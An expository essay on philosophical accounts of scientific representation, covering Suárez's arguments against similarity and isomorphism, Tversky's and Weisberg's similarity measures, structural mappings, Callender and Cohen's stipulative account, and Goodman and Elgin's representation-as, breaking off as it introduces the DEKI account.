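# Objections to similarity, isomorphism and denotation accounts of representation

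## What a theory of representation must explain

Scientists represent the world with graphs, maps, equations, scale models and photographs. For philosophers of science, the problem of representation is to say what makes any of these things a representation of something else. Three common answers are that the two things are similar, that they share a structure, and that one denotes the other, as a name denotes its bearer. All three face objections, some of which go back to debates about pictures.

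In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Mauricio Suárez discusses an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge at Edinburgh, a sheet of paper with a pattern of lines that correspond to the bridge's steel beams. He asks what makes the graph represent the bridge, however incomplete or inaccurate it may be. Several facts could be the answer. The graph has the bridge's proportions, and its lines meet in the same pattern as the beams. An engineer drew it to show the bridge, and other engineers read it that way. All of these can be true at once, so a closer look at the graph will not settle which of them makes it a representation and which merely accompany its being one.

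### The schema

In this case the graph is the vehicle and the bridge is its target. (Suárez writes "source" for "vehicle".) In a portrait, the canvas is the vehicle and the sitter is the target. The two words name roles, and anything can in principle fill either of them. A theory of representation has to complete the following schema:

V represents T if and only if ___

A theory of representation must state a condition that is necessary, meaning it holds in every case of representation, and sufficient, meaning it holds in no other case. A counterexample is therefore either a vehicle that represents its target without meeting the condition, or a pair of objects that meet the condition although neither represents the other.

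The condition may mention more than V and T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen in May 2026) gives its general form as a relation C(V, T, x₁, …, xₙ), where n is zero or more and the x's stand for further factors, such as a user's purposes or a community's practices. If n is zero, only facts about V and T count. Otherwise, the same two objects could stand in the relation for one group of users and not for another. Much of the dispute over similarity and shared structure is about whether n can be zero.

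Philosophers also disagree about the scope of a theory of representation. Some want a theory of scientific representation alone. Others follow Gabriele Contessa and ask about "epistemic representation", which covers anything people can reason with to learn about its target, including speed-camera photographs as well as climate models. The choice matters for the objections because several of the best-known counterexamples are paintings. A philosopher who defends a theory of scientific models only can set these aside as irrelevant, but she must then explain what separates scientific representations from the rest.

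### Representation, accuracy and use

In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen suggest that some of the most contested debates in this literature concern non-issues. Frigg and Nguyen are less dismissive, but they also deny that there is a single problem of representation, and count at least five. Three questions are easy to confuse: what makes something a representation, what makes it accurate, and what a user relies on when reasoning with it.

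In his 2010 survey article *Scientific Representation*, Suárez uses the bridge example to separate representation from accuracy. If the same pattern of lines represented the tensile forces on a telegraph line instead, its accuracy might be quite different. We therefore have to know what a graph represents before we can judge how accurate it is. An inaccurate representation still represents its target. A caricature is still a picture of its subject, and J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, which physicists gave up long ago, is still a model of the atom.

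A defender of similarity can accept all this by holding that a small amount of similarity makes a vehicle a representation and that a larger amount makes it a better one. Separating the two questions does not refute her, but she must say how little similarity is enough and accept that anything below that level does not represent the target, even badly.

Even when the vehicle and target stay the same, accuracy also depends on which relation between them the reader relies on. In Suárez's examples, someone who uses the angles and lengths of the lines as a guide to the steel cantilevers will find the graph quite accurate. Someone who reads off the height of the railway above the water will find it less accurate, because the drawing gives one height and the real one varies with the time and the day. The graph gets the shape of the Forth's basin grossly wrong. The colour of the ink is a poor guide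 to the colour of the bridge, and the texture of the paper is a very unreliable guide to the bridge's strength.

### Constituents and means

Suárez draws a distinction from this observation, and the rest of the debate depends on it. He defines its two parts roughly as follows.

- Constituent: R is the constituent of representation if and only if, for every vehicle V and target T, V represents T exactly when R holds between V and T, together with whatever further elements belong to the relation.
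- Means: on a particular occasion, R′ is the means by which V represents T if someone who is using V on that occasion relies on R′ to reach conclusions about T.

The constituent of representation is a single relation that must hold in every case of representation. The means can change from one pair of objects to the next, and even for one pair it can change with the user and the occasion. One engineer may compare ratios of lengths on a graph of a bridge, while a colleague counts how many lines meet at each point. They use different means, but the graph represents the same bridge for both. Suárez concludes that means and constituents differ, since at most one of the many means could be identical with the constituent.

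This modest conclusion leaves open the possibility that one of the means is the constituent after all, or that a single relation underlies all of them. The notion of means is also looser than its definition suggests. In the 2004 paper, Suárez includes isomorphism, similarity, instantiation, truth and stipulation among the common means, but it is hard to see how an engineer could use a stipulation to work out the length of a girder.

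Even so, the distinction determines what an objection can show. Evidence about how scientists reason bears on the means. If a physicist uses an equation to work out a particle's behaviour without ever comparing the two, then similarity is not her means. But the equation and the particle might still share some feature that she never consults, and a theory of the constituent could rest on that feature. A proposed constituent is supposed to cover every case, so one clear counterexample refutes it, whatever the habits of working scientists. The same relation could still be a means of representation. Suárez himself holds that similarity and isomorphism are common means of representation in science, but he denies that they are universal means or that either is the constituent. Defending the usefulness of similarity in modelling therefore does not save it as a constituent.

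### Conditions of adequacy

Frigg and Nguyen set five conditions that any completed schema should meet. One is that a theory must explain how people reason about a vehicle and arrive at claims about its target. They call this the surrogative reasoning condition, after a phrase Chris Swoyer used in 1991. For example, a doctor examines an X-ray and forms a view about a patient's bones, and an engineer can learn something about steel by working on paper. The condition distinguishes models from names, since nobody can work out the span of the Forth Rail Bridge from its name.

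They also require a theory to allow for misrepresentation. If the graph is inaccurate about the bridge, the theory must classify it as a misrepresentation of the bridge rather than as no representation of it at all.

Targetless models, which are models of things that do not exist, raise a related difficulty. Physicists once built models of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Chemists had models of phlogiston, and biologists have modelled populations with four sexes. Frigg and Nguyen ask for less here than they do elsewhere. They say a theory should help us understand how such models work, but it need not count them as representations in the same sense as models with real targets. Some accounts deny that they are representations at all.

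Representation has a direction, and this condition causes the most trouble for similarity accounts. A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Frigg and Nguyen take this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and require every theory to explain where the direction comes from.

Their remaining condition concerns mathematics. Many models consist largely of equations, and in 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why mathematics should be so useful in the natural sciences. A theory of how mathematical models represent physical systems has to include some answer, because a mathematical model of a bridge, for example, has no beams or cantilevers to compare with those of the bridge.

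Accounts that easily meet some of these conditions have trouble with others. If a vehicle represents whatever someone decides it stands for, then direction and error are easy to explain, because the decision picks out a target and can be made even when the vehicle is thoroughly misleading. But the decision alone gives no reason to expect that anyone could learn about the target from the vehicle. Similarity readily explains learning, because a user can read the features the two share off the vehicle, but it has no obvious way to explain why the graph represents the bridge and not the other way round.

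### Theories that leave out the user

*Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism* (Suárez 2003) objects to theories that "radically naturalize" representation, meaning those that treat scientists' purposes and intentions as inessential to it. These theories are reductive because they define representation in terms of another relation, and naturalist, in Suárez's sense, because that relation involves only facts about the vehicle and the target. In the general form above, n is zero for these theories. Suárez was still arguing against them two decades later. Hudson's (2024) review of his book *Inference and Representation* cites his description of reductive naturalism as identifying representation with a "set of facts about the properties of the relata", without reference to the interests, desires and purposes of inquirers.

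On the similarity account, V represents T if and only if the two are similar, that is, share properties. On the simplest structural account, V represents T if and only if their structures are isomorphic, meaning that their parts match one to one and the relations among the parts are preserved. Few philosophers have held either view in so bare a form, but these versions show clearly what a theory that doesn't mention users would have to achieve.

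Such a theory is appealing because it would let anyone settle whether the graph represents the bridge by examining the two, without asking what the engineer had in mind. It would also fit the fact that good scientific representations are not arbitrary. Suárez grants that they convey specific information about their targets that a randomly chosen sign could not, and he traces the old metaphor of the mirror to this feature. He treats similarity and isomorphism as attempts to make the metaphor precise.

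A naturalist theory is also attractive because it could avoid a circularity. An engineer who intends her drawing to be of the Forth Rail Bridge already has a thought about the bridge. If her intention explains why the drawing represents the bridge, something else has to explain why her thought does. Callender and Cohen accept this consequence. They derive all other representation from mental states and leave the mental states to the philosophy of mind. A naturalist theory that worked might explain both the drawing and the thought, since it would presuppose no thoughts about anything. The question of what makes something a representation also arises for brains and trained neural networks, where researchers say that a pattern of internal activity represents a place or an object although no engineer has assigned it a target. Astobiza considers whether Suárez's analysis, which was made for scientific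 models, can extend to patterns of activity in a nervous system, and concludes that it cannot.

### The five arguments

Suárez brought five arguments against the similarity and structural accounts in 2003, and listed them again in the paper of the following year.

- The argument from variety: scientists reason from vehicles to targets by many different means, and neither similarity nor isomorphism is among the means in every case.
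- The logical argument: everything is similar to itself, and similarity runs both ways, as isomorphism does, whereas the graph does not represent itself and the bridge does not represent the graph.
- The argument from misrepresentation: the two accounts cannot deal properly with inaccurate representations, or with cases in which someone takes a vehicle to represent a thing that is not its target.
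- The non-sufficiency argument: two objects can be similar or isomorphic although neither represents the other.
- The non-necessity argument: a vehicle can represent a target to which it is neither similar nor isomorphic.

Suárez directs the argument from variety at the means of representation and the other four arguments at its constituents. He credits the logical argument to Goodman, who had argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) against the idea that pictures represent by resemblance. Goodman's book also contains the idea behind the non-sufficiency argument. In a passage quoted in Bangert's *Sympathie mimétique* (2020), he maintains that no degree of resemblance is enough to establish reference, and adds that "Denotation is the core of representation and is independent of resemblance". Goodman was preparing the way for his own theory. Suárez's 2003 paper adopts part of his criticism but not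 the theory, and its stated targets are similarity and isomorphism, so it remains to be seen how many of the five arguments also count against denotation.

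## The case for similarity and shared structure

Any two things share some property. A teapot and the Forth Rail Bridge are both material objects, so if sharing a property were enough for representation, each would represent the other. Defenders of similarity therefore require more than a shared property. In *Explaining Science* (1988), the philosopher Ronald Giere held that a model must be similar to a real system in certain respects and to certain degrees. His example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a Newtonian model in which two particles attract each other with an inverse-square force. The positions and velocities of the earth and the moon are very close to those of the particles. Position and velocity are the respects, and "very close" is the degree. Giere uses the term "theoretical hypothesis" for a statement that specifies both. This hypothesis makes no claim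 about colour or texture, so the particles need not resemble the earth and the moon in those respects.

A theoretical hypothesis also explains how people learn from a model. An astronomer can work out where the model's two particles will be tomorrow night. If the hypothesis is true, the earth and the moon will be close to the corresponding positions, so she knows where to point her telescope.

Another reason Giere preferred similarity to shared structure is that similarity is more inclusive. Scientists often model the water in a pipe as a continuous fluid, although water consists of separate molecules. The model gets the structure of water wrong, but the modelled fluid flows much as water does. Having the same structure is one way of being similar, so a similarity theorist can accept every case that a structural theorist accepts, as well as cases like this one.

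### Measuring similarity

Giere's phrase leaves similarity unanalysed. Nelson Goodman complained in 1972 that calling two things similar only labels an unknown relation. He also argued that no measure of similarity could be independent of context. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, illustrates the point with a green square, a red square and a red circle. The squares share a shape and the red figures share a colour, and nothing about the three figures makes one of these pairs more alike than the other. W. V. O. Quine thought that mature sciences do without a general notion of similarity.

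Psychologists had meanwhile tried to measure it. On the geometric approach, which Roger Shepard helped to develop, each object is a point in a space with one dimension for each property, and two objects are similar to the extent that their points are close. A colour, for instance, has coordinates for lightness, hue and saturation. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, accepted this for colours and tones but not for faces, countries or personalities, which seem to differ in many qualitative features and not along a few scales. He proposed to compare sets of features instead. The similarity of an object a to an object b is

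s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

where the symbols have the following meanings.

- A and B are the sets of features that a and b have.
- A∩B is the set of features they have in common, A−B contains the features that only a has, and B−A contains those that only b has.
- f assigns a number to each set of features, according to how salient those features are. In the simplest case it counts them.
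- θ, α and β are weights, none of them negative, which fix how much the common features add to the score and how much the other two sets take away.

Tversky derives this formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs of objects by similarity. He assumes that the ranking depends only on the three sets A∩B, A−B and B−A, and that two objects become more similar when they gain a common feature or when one loses a feature that the other lacks. He also assumes, roughly, that the combined effect of any two of the sets does not depend on what is in the third. With two further technical assumptions, he proves that some choice of f and the weights reproduces the entire ranking.

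His example of block letters shows how the formula works. Let the features be the strokes of each letter, let f count them, and set θ = 1 and α = β = ½. The letter E has four strokes, F has three of the same four, and I has only the upright. The scores are

s(E,F) = 3 − ½(1) − ½(0) = 2.5

s(F,I) = 1 − ½(2) − ½(0) = 0

s(E,I) = 1 − ½(3) − ½(0) = −0.5

E is therefore more similar to F than to I, and I is more similar to F than to E. The negative score has no special meaning, because Tversky's scale has no fixed zero point. If α and β differ, the score can change when the two objects swap places, which will matter for the logical argument.

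Tversky also tested the formula against people's judgements. He had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs among twelve kinds of transport, from aeroplanes to sleds, while another 40 people listed the characteristic features of each kind, 324 in all. Ratings were higher for pairs with more features in common (a correlation of 0.68) and lower for pairs with more features that belonged to only one member (−0.36). The approach has lasted, and the philosopher Nina Poth describes it as a groundwork for models of similarity and categorisation.

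These results support the formula as an account of how people judge similarity, which is all Tversky claimed for it, but they do not remove Goodman's difficulty. If f gives more weight to colour than to shape, the two red figures are the most similar pair, and if it gives more weight to shape, the two squares are. The formula shows where context comes in, but it does not determine f or the features. In Tversky's account, a person comparing two things first extracts a short list of relevant features from everything she knows about them.

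### Weisberg's account of models

Weisberg applies Tversky's formula to scientific models and their targets. His main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the 1970s. Schelling placed dimes and nickels on a chessboard to stand for people from two groups, each of whom wants at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to belong to their own group. Anyone with fewer moves to the nearest empty square, and everyone else stays put. In a computer version with 2,000 agents on a 51 × 51 grid, a random arrangement settled into segregated clusters after 14 steps, although no agent wanted to live in a segregated area.

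Philadelphia also has racial clusters, but its streets do not form a perfect grid and its residents almost certainly do not all follow one simple rule. Weisberg argues that if Schelling's mechanism is still part of the reason for the clusters, the model is similar to the city, although it is neither a true description of the city nor isomorphic to it.

To say how similar, he divides the features into two kinds. Attributes are states and patterns, such as the clusters. Mechanisms are the rules that take a system from one state to the next, such as the rule for moving house. If M stands for the model's features and T for the target's, with the subscript a for attributes and m for mechanisms, Tversky's formula becomes

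S(m,t) = θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ) − αf(Mₐ−Tₐ) − βf(Mₘ−Tₘ) − γf(Tₐ−Mₐ) − δf(Tₘ−Mₘ)

The first two terms raise the similarity score for features that the model shares with the target. The next two lower it for features that only the model has, and the last two lower it for features that only the target has. Weisberg then turns the formula into a ratio, which always lies between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, with equal weights, the ratio is the number of shared features divided by the number of features that at least one of the two has.

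Suppose Schelling's model and a city share three attributes and one mechanism. The model alone has one attribute (the regular grid) and one mechanism (the same simple preference for everybody), while the city alone has two attributes and two mechanisms. They share four features out of ten, so the score is 0.4.

A scientist may have a more limited aim. Schelling wanted to show how segregation could arise, so his model had to reproduce the pattern, but any plausible mechanism would do. Weisberg measures success at this aim by dividing the number of shared attributes by the model's total number of attributes, which gives 3/4 in the example. This fraction ignores the attributes that the model leaves out, so a model with a single attribute would score perfectly if the city shared it. Whether this is a fault depends on how much of the pattern the scientist wanted to reproduce.

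Weisberg's account has an advantage over isomorphism because it scores how similar a model is to its target. The score can show that a model fits fairly well or that a revision has improved it, which isomorphism alone cannot do because two structures are either isomorphic or not. But the score depends on which features the scientists include and how much weight they give them. Weisberg expects background theory to settle the weights in the best cases, and reasonable scientists to disagree in others. He accepts that a model can become more or less similar to its target because the scientists' interests have changed, and he says that similarity in his sense depends partly on the modeller's intentions. It is therefore not a relation between the vehicle and the target alone. A naturalist would have to fix the features and weights without mentioning anybody's interests, and Weisberg does not show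 how to do that.

It is also unclear what it means for a model and its target to share a feature. Khosrowi's *Getting Serious about Shared Features* considers three answers: the features are identical, quantitatively close enough, or sufficiently similar. He argues that each faces significant challenges. Identity is too strict for most models. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, discuss a scale model of San Francisco Bay whose Froude number (a quantity engineers use to compare flows) is close but not equal to the real bay's. Weisberg can treat "having a Froude number within 0.1 of the bay's" as a single feature that the model and the bay share, but qualitative features have no such interval. And if features count as shared when they are sufficiently similar, the analysis of similarity relies on similarity again.

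Similarity accounts face a different problem with models that are not physical objects. A physics student may reason about a pendulum that exists nowhere in space or time. Frigg and Nguyen ask how such a pendulum could have a length or a mass, as it must to share these properties with the pendulum in a clock. Structural accounts look better here, because they require only that the relations in the vehicle match those in the target.

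### Structures and mappings

A structure ⟨U, R⟩ is a non-empty set U of objects together with a set R of relations on those objects. In one of Frigg and Nguyen's examples, the objects are a, b and c. Only a has a certain property, and a relation holds from a to b, from b to c, and from a to c. The objects might be three books, of which only a is green, with "is heavier than" as the relation, or three iron rods, with "is hotter than" as the relation. The structure is the same in both cases because it includes only which objects have the property and which pairs stand in the relation, so ink on paper can have the same structure as a railway.

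Structural accounts require a mapping that matches objects in one structure with objects in the other. They differ over how strict the mapping has to be.

- Isomorphism: f pairs every object in each structure with exactly one object in the other, and a relation holds among objects in the first structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners. For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo finish a race in that order, and a results sheet lists their names from top to bottom. One runner finished before another exactly when her name stands above the other's.
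- Homomorphism: f sends every object in the first structure to an object in the second, possibly several to the same one, and whenever a relation holds in the first, the corresponding relation holds in the second. For example, a railway company sets its fare zones so that a station at least as far from the centre as another has at least as high a zone number. The converse can fail, since two stations in one zone may lie at different distances.
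- Isomorphic embedding: f is an isomorphism between the whole of one structure and a part of the other. For example, a sheet that lists only the three medallists embeds in the full finishing order of forty runners. The order of the three is the same in both, and the other thirty-seven runners have no counterpart on the sheet.
- Partial isomorphism: a relation may hold for some pairs of objects, fail for others and remain open for the rest, and f pairs the objects one to one so that "holds" always matches "holds" and "fails" always matches "fails". For example, the judges know that Ana beat Ben and Cleo but have not decided whether Ben beat Cleo, and the results sheet leaves the same question open. The sheet and the judges' findings agree on everything that either of them settles.

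Andreas Bartels defends homomorphism, as Elisabeth Lloyd and Brent Mundy did before him. A homomorphism can map several objects to one, so a simple structure can correspond to a much more detailed one. Bas van Fraassen and Michael Redhead prefer embeddings, which allow one structure to contain more than the other.

Newton da Costa, Steven French and Otávio Bueno favour partial isomorphism. French and James Ladyman illustrate the motive for it with Mary Hesse's example of the billiard-ball model of a gas. The mass and velocity of the balls represent those of the gas particles, but their colour represents nothing. Physicists may not yet know whether other features of the balls correspond to anything in the gas. A partial structure can record these open questions and be filled in gradually as research settles them. Philosophers disagree about whether partial isomorphism can also deal with a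 model that distorts its target.

### Four stations on a list

An example shows how a structure-preserving mapping helps someone reason with a vehicle. A sheet of paper lists the stations on a branch line in the order Ashby, Barton, Corley, Denby. The vehicle's objects are the four printed names, and its relation is "stands between". The target's objects are the four stations, and its relation is "lies between", meaning that a train from one outer station to the other must pass through the middle one. The mapping f sends each name to the station with that name.

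For f to be an isomorphism, "stands between" must hold for three names exactly when "lies between" holds for the three corresponding stations. There are four ways to choose three names out of four, and in each group one name stands between the other two. Since those two can come in either order, "stands between" holds for eight of the twenty-four ordered triples. If the stations lie along the track in the order listed, "lies between" holds for the eight corresponding triples of stations and no others, so f is an isomorphism.

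Now suppose that a passenger at Barton wants to know whether the train to Denby passes through Corley. She reasons as follows.

1. On the list, "Corley" stands between "Barton" and "Denby".
2. The mapping takes these three names to the stations Barton, Corley and Denby.
3. The mapping preserves "between", so Corley lies between Barton and Denby.
4. The train to Denby therefore passes through Corley.

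She has reached a true conclusion about the railway without looking at it. The list can also show facts its author did not know. He may have known only that Barton lies between Ashby and Corley and that Corley lies between Barton and Denby. When he writes the names in a column that fits both facts, the column also shows Barton between Ashby and Denby. The conclusion is reliable because stations on a single line of track are ordered in the same way as names in a column. If the track were a loop, a train could run from Ashby to Denby the other way, without passing Barton.

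The mapping also determines which conclusions the passenger should not draw. The names are evenly spaced on the paper but the stations are not evenly spaced along the track, so f does not preserve distance, and she would be wrong to conclude that Corley is as far from Barton as from Denby. Weaker mappings support fewer conclusions. A passenger who knows only the fare zones can tell that a station with a higher zone number is further out, but she cannot tell which of two stations in the same zone is further out. A structural account lets us identify in advance which inferences are safe, namely those that depend only on relations the mapping preserves.

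This is the main argument in favour of structural accounts. Swoyer tied surrogative reasoning to structure-preserving mappings and defined a family of them for the purpose, which he called Δ/Ψ-morphisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as an advantage of the structural view that mappings let scientists turn truths about a model into claims about its target. But the example also shows that structure alone does not determine which mapping to use. If f sent "Ashby" to Denby, "Barton" to Corley, "Corley" to Barton and "Denby" to Ashby, it would preserve "between" just as well. The passenger knows which mapping to use because she can read the names.

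The other argument is that shared structure can explain why mathematics applies to the world. If we number the stations from 1 to 4 in the order of the list, 2 lies between 1 and 4, just as Barton lies between Ashby and Denby. We can also subtract to find that Denby is the third stop after Ashby, since 4 − 1 = 3. Arithmetic gives us these facts about the railway even though numbers are not part of the track. Michael Resnik and Stewart Shapiro hold that mathematics is the study of structures. If they are right, arithmetic applies to the railway because whatever a mathematician proves about a structure is true of everything that has that structure. Similarity provides no comparable explanation unless it is similarity of structure.

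### The structure of the target

The railway is a convenient example because its stations are obvious objects. Other targets can be divided into objects in more than one way. Frigg (2006), in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, considers the shape of a methane molecule, whose four hydrogen atoms form a regular tetrahedron. If the objects are the corners and the relation is "an edge joins them", the structure has four objects and six related pairs. If the objects are the edges and the relation is "they meet at a corner", it has six objects and twelve related pairs. The two structures cannot be isomorphic because they have different numbers of objects, yet both belong to the same molecule.

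A well-known model in ecology, x′ = Rx(1 − x), has the same feature. Here x is the density of a population in one generation, x′ the density in the next, and R the growth rate. The equation fits a population of insects only if the ecologist treats whole generations, rather than individual insects, as the objects and assumes that generations do not overlap.

Frigg concludes that a target has a particular structure only under a description, so a theory of representation must include descriptions as well as structures. A structural theorist could answer that methane has both structures whether or not anyone describes it, and that a vehicle need match only one of them. This answer keeps users out of the theory, but it also gives every target a great many structures, which makes it easier for a vehicle to match something it does not represent.

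Another reply, which goes back to Patrick Suppes, is that the immediate target of a scientific model is a data model, a set of measurements that scientists have already put into mathematical form. The mapping then connects two mathematical structures. Frigg rejects this proposal because he argues that models represent phenomena, not data. For example, an ecologist's model is about the insects, even if she tests it against a table of counts.

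### Who has defended these views

The structural account grew out of the semantic view of theories, on which a scientific theory is a collection of models rather than a set of sentences. Most advocates of the semantic view took these models to be structures in the sense defined above, but few set out to say what representation is. Frigg admits that he extrapolated the isomorphism account from the writings of van Fraassen, da Costa, French, Bueno and others. In 1960, J. B. Ubbink gave a rare explicit statement of the account, making isomorphism necessary and sufficient for one thing to be a model of another. According to Frigg and Nguyen, when representation became a popular topic in the 2000s, many advocates of the semantic view either moved away from the isomorphism account or pointed out that they had never held it.

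Giere and van Fraassen both build users into their accounts, though critics often cite them as pure defenders of similarity and isomorphism. Giere says that scientists do the representing, and van Fraassen requires that someone use the structure to represent. Bueno and French also allow that representation depends partly on how people use a model. Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi, however, argued in 2012 that the semantics of scientific models should rest on a relation between model and world that does not depend on anybody's mind.

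## The case for denotation

If scientists decide what a model represents, as Giere and van Fraassen both allow, the model may not need to resemble its target at all. Goodman had already drawn this conclusion about pictures when he made denotation, not resemblance, the core of representation.

Names are the simplest case of denotation, but Goodman and the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who developed his theory, apply the term more widely, as Frigg and Nguyen (2017) explain in *Scientific Representation Is Representation-As*. The word "red" denotes each red thing, a portrait denotes its sitter, and a picture of the hydrogen atom denotes every hydrogen atom. Part of a vehicle can also have its own target. In Goodman's example, a portrait of the Duke and Duchess of Wellington denotes the couple, and part of it denotes the Duke. Similarly, one line on the engineer's graph can denote a single beam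 while the whole graph denotes the Forth Rail Bridge.

Words show that one thing can stand for another without looking like it. Most portraits do look like their sitters, but a portrait that doesn't is still of its sitter. Henry VIII agreed to marry Anne of Cleves after seeing only Holbein's painting of her, and annulled the marriage because she looked so unlike it, but the painting was still of Anne. A defender of similarity could reply that it resembled her in some respects, since it showed a young woman. But it resembled countless other young women in the same way, so a resemblance this slight cannot explain why it is of Anne.

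Denotation also runs in one direction, from vehicle to target, which likeness does not. This leaves open what makes a vehicle denote one thing rather than another. Elgin says that people can establish denotation by fiat, as they do when they name a child. Painters often rely on a caption, and in other cases the explanation may involve a chain of causes leading back to the target.

### Representation by stipulation

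Callender and Cohen apply the idea of fiat to scientific models. *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* defends a two-stage programme they call General Griceanism, after Paul Grice, who explained what speakers mean in terms of what they intend their hearers to believe.

1. Explain derivative representations, such as words, drawings and models, in terms of a small class of fundamental ones, which are usually mental states.
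2. Explain how the fundamental representations come to represent anything, without appealing to further representations.

They illustrate the first stage with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. Revere and a friend agree that one lantern in a church tower will mean the British are coming by land, and two will mean they are coming by sea. When the friend hangs two lanterns, he intends Revere to believe that the British are coming by sea. The agreement and the intention explain why the lanterns represent what they do. If the friend hung one lantern by mistake, Revere would form a false belief, but the lantern would still represent an approach by land.

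Almost anything can serve as a vehicle on this view. Someone at dinner can stipulate that the salt shaker represents Madagascar. If her companion then asks which land mass she likes best, she can draw attention to the shaker, and he will understand her if he knows about the stipulation. According to Callender and Cohen, an engineer's drawing represents a bridge in the same way: its maker stipulates that it does, and intends the people who see it to believe so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting account Stipulative Fiat:

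V represents T if and only if a user of V stipulates that V represents T

"Represents" appears on both sides, which looks circular. But on the right it describes what the user has in mind, and the second stage is supposed to explain how people can have things in mind.

Callender and Cohen give three main reasons for treating models as derivative. First, it is economical, because a single explanation would cover lanterns, paintings and equations. Second, scientists use words, pictures and models to represent the same target, such as an electron, and it would be surprising if these represented it in unrelated ways. Third, the boundary between science and other activities is unclear. Whether Freud's model of the unconscious represents anything, and how, should not depend on whether psychoanalysis counts as a science.

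Callender and Cohen still find a use for similarity and shared structure. An upturned right hand has roughly the shape of Michigan, so it is convenient for showing where a town lies. A left hand could represent Michigan too, but it would be harder to interpret. In Suárez's terms, likeness can be a means of representation without being its constituent. Callender and Cohen suspect that Giere already concedes this in his later view. They argue that if scientists choose the relevant similarities case by case, the stipulation is what establishes the representation, and talk of similarity adds nothing.

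One objection is that nobody can learn the geography of Madagascar from a salt shaker. Callender and Cohen reply that the shaker can still represent Madagascar, even though it is a poor choice of vehicle. Another objection is that stipulation may not always succeed. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument" by the word "glory", and philosophers of language doubt that a private decision can give a word such a meaning. Similar doubts arise about a scientist who privately decides that her model represents something no colleague would connect with it. Callender and Cohen can say that she represents the target but fails to communicate, although this makes representation a very minor achievement.

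One can reject Stipulative Fiat and still accept General Griceanism. As Adam Toon pointed out in 2010, the programme requires only that models owe their representational powers to something more fundamental. Quentin Ruyant has since proposed a version in which mental states, purposeful behaviour and a community's shared practices together replace the single act of stipulation.

### What the second stage leaves open

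The first stage of the programme replaces a question about models with a question about minds. Callender and Cohen call this step relatively trivial and the second stage a deep metaphysical mystery. They mention several theories that might complete the second stage, but do not choose among them. Some explain what a mental state represents by its role in a person's thinking, others by the information it carries or by its biological function.

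This neutrality limits what Callender and Cohen's argument can show against the similarity and structural accounts. On one theory they mention, which they trace to Churchland, a mental state represents its target because the two occupy similar positions in an abstract space. If that theory were correct, a kind of similarity would constitute mental representation, and all other representation would depend on it. Callender and Cohen accept this possibility but add that it would give defenders of similarity less than they want, because the similarity would hold between the world and mental states, not models. So one can believe that models represent by stipulation even if thoughts represent by similarity.

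### Two claims about denotation

Philosophers who base representation on denotation may be making either of two claims.

- Full analysis: V represents T if and only if V denotes T.
- Necessary condition: V represents T only if V denotes T, and other conditions must also hold.

On the full analysis, denotation is both necessary and sufficient for representation. A weaker claim is that it is necessary. A vehicle that denotes something without representing it would refute the full analysis but not the weaker claim. Names are such vehicles if representation has to support surrogative reasoning, which means using the vehicle to draw conclusions about its target. A vehicle that represents its target without denoting it would refute both claims.

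Callender and Cohen's view comes close to the full analysis when the target is an object, though they do not state it in terms of denotation, and their stipulations can also attach whole facts to a vehicle, as with the lanterns. Goodman and Elgin hold that most pictures and models do more than denote. They accept the full analysis only for the notion that Frigg and Nguyen write as "representation-of", where V is a representation-of T if and only if V denotes T.

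R. I. G. Hughes's *Models and Representation* (1997) gave an early account of what models do besides denote. It distinguishes three components of modelling in physics: denotation, demonstration and interpretation. One of his examples is a geometrical figure that Galileo used to solve a problem about motion. In a simplified version, the base of a right-angled triangle denotes the time during which a body accelerates steadily from rest, and the height above each point of the base denotes its speed at that moment. The demonstration uses only geometry to show that the triangle has the same area as a rectangle on the same base with half the triangle's greatest height. Area stands for distance, so the physicist interprets this result to mean that the body travels as far as it would have over the same time at a constant half of its final speed.

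Hughes suggested only that looking for the three components gives some insight into how a theoretical model represents, not that they are necessary and sufficient conditions. Suárez, in *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice*, defends a similar reading, on which the account describes what people do with models and makes no claim about a deeper nature of representation. A counterexample to any component would therefore damage Hughes's account less than it would a definition.

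### Representation-as

Goodman and Elgin observe that a picture often represents its subject as something. For example, a well-known caricature represents Winston Churchill as a bulldog. His name and his passport photograph also denote him without representing him as a bulldog, so denotation alone cannot explain how the caricature does this. Goodman and Elgin add three further notions to explain it.

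What kind of picture something is and what it denotes are independent. A caricature that shows a bulldog is a bulldog-picture, whatever it denotes, and a unicorn-picture can exist although it denotes nothing. Goodman and Elgin use the general term "Z-representation", where Z may be a bulldog, a unicorn or an economy.

The second notion is exemplification, in which a vehicle has a property and refers to it by having it. A paint company's sample card has a colour, a shape and a date of manufacture, but in a paint shop it exemplifies only the colour. In a geometry lesson, the same card could exemplify being rectangular. Unlike denotation, exemplification requires more than stipulation, because the vehicle must have the property, so a blue card cannot exemplify redness.

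The last notion, imputation, is ascribing a property to the target. Together, these notions give this definition: V represents T as Z if and only if V denotes T, V is a Z-representation that exemplifies certain properties associated with Z, and V imputes those properties, or related ones, to T. The caricature denotes Churchill, exemplifies aggressiveness and relentlessness, and imputes them to him. Goodman and Elgin say it has such properties metaphorically, since a sheet of paper is not literally relentless.

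### The DEKI account

Metaphor is an awkward basis for a theory of scientific models, and "related properties" could mean almost anything. Frigg and Nguyen try to fix both problems with their DEKI account, named after denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Their main example in *The turn of the valve* (2017) is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, which models an economy using water that flows through pipes and collects in tanks.

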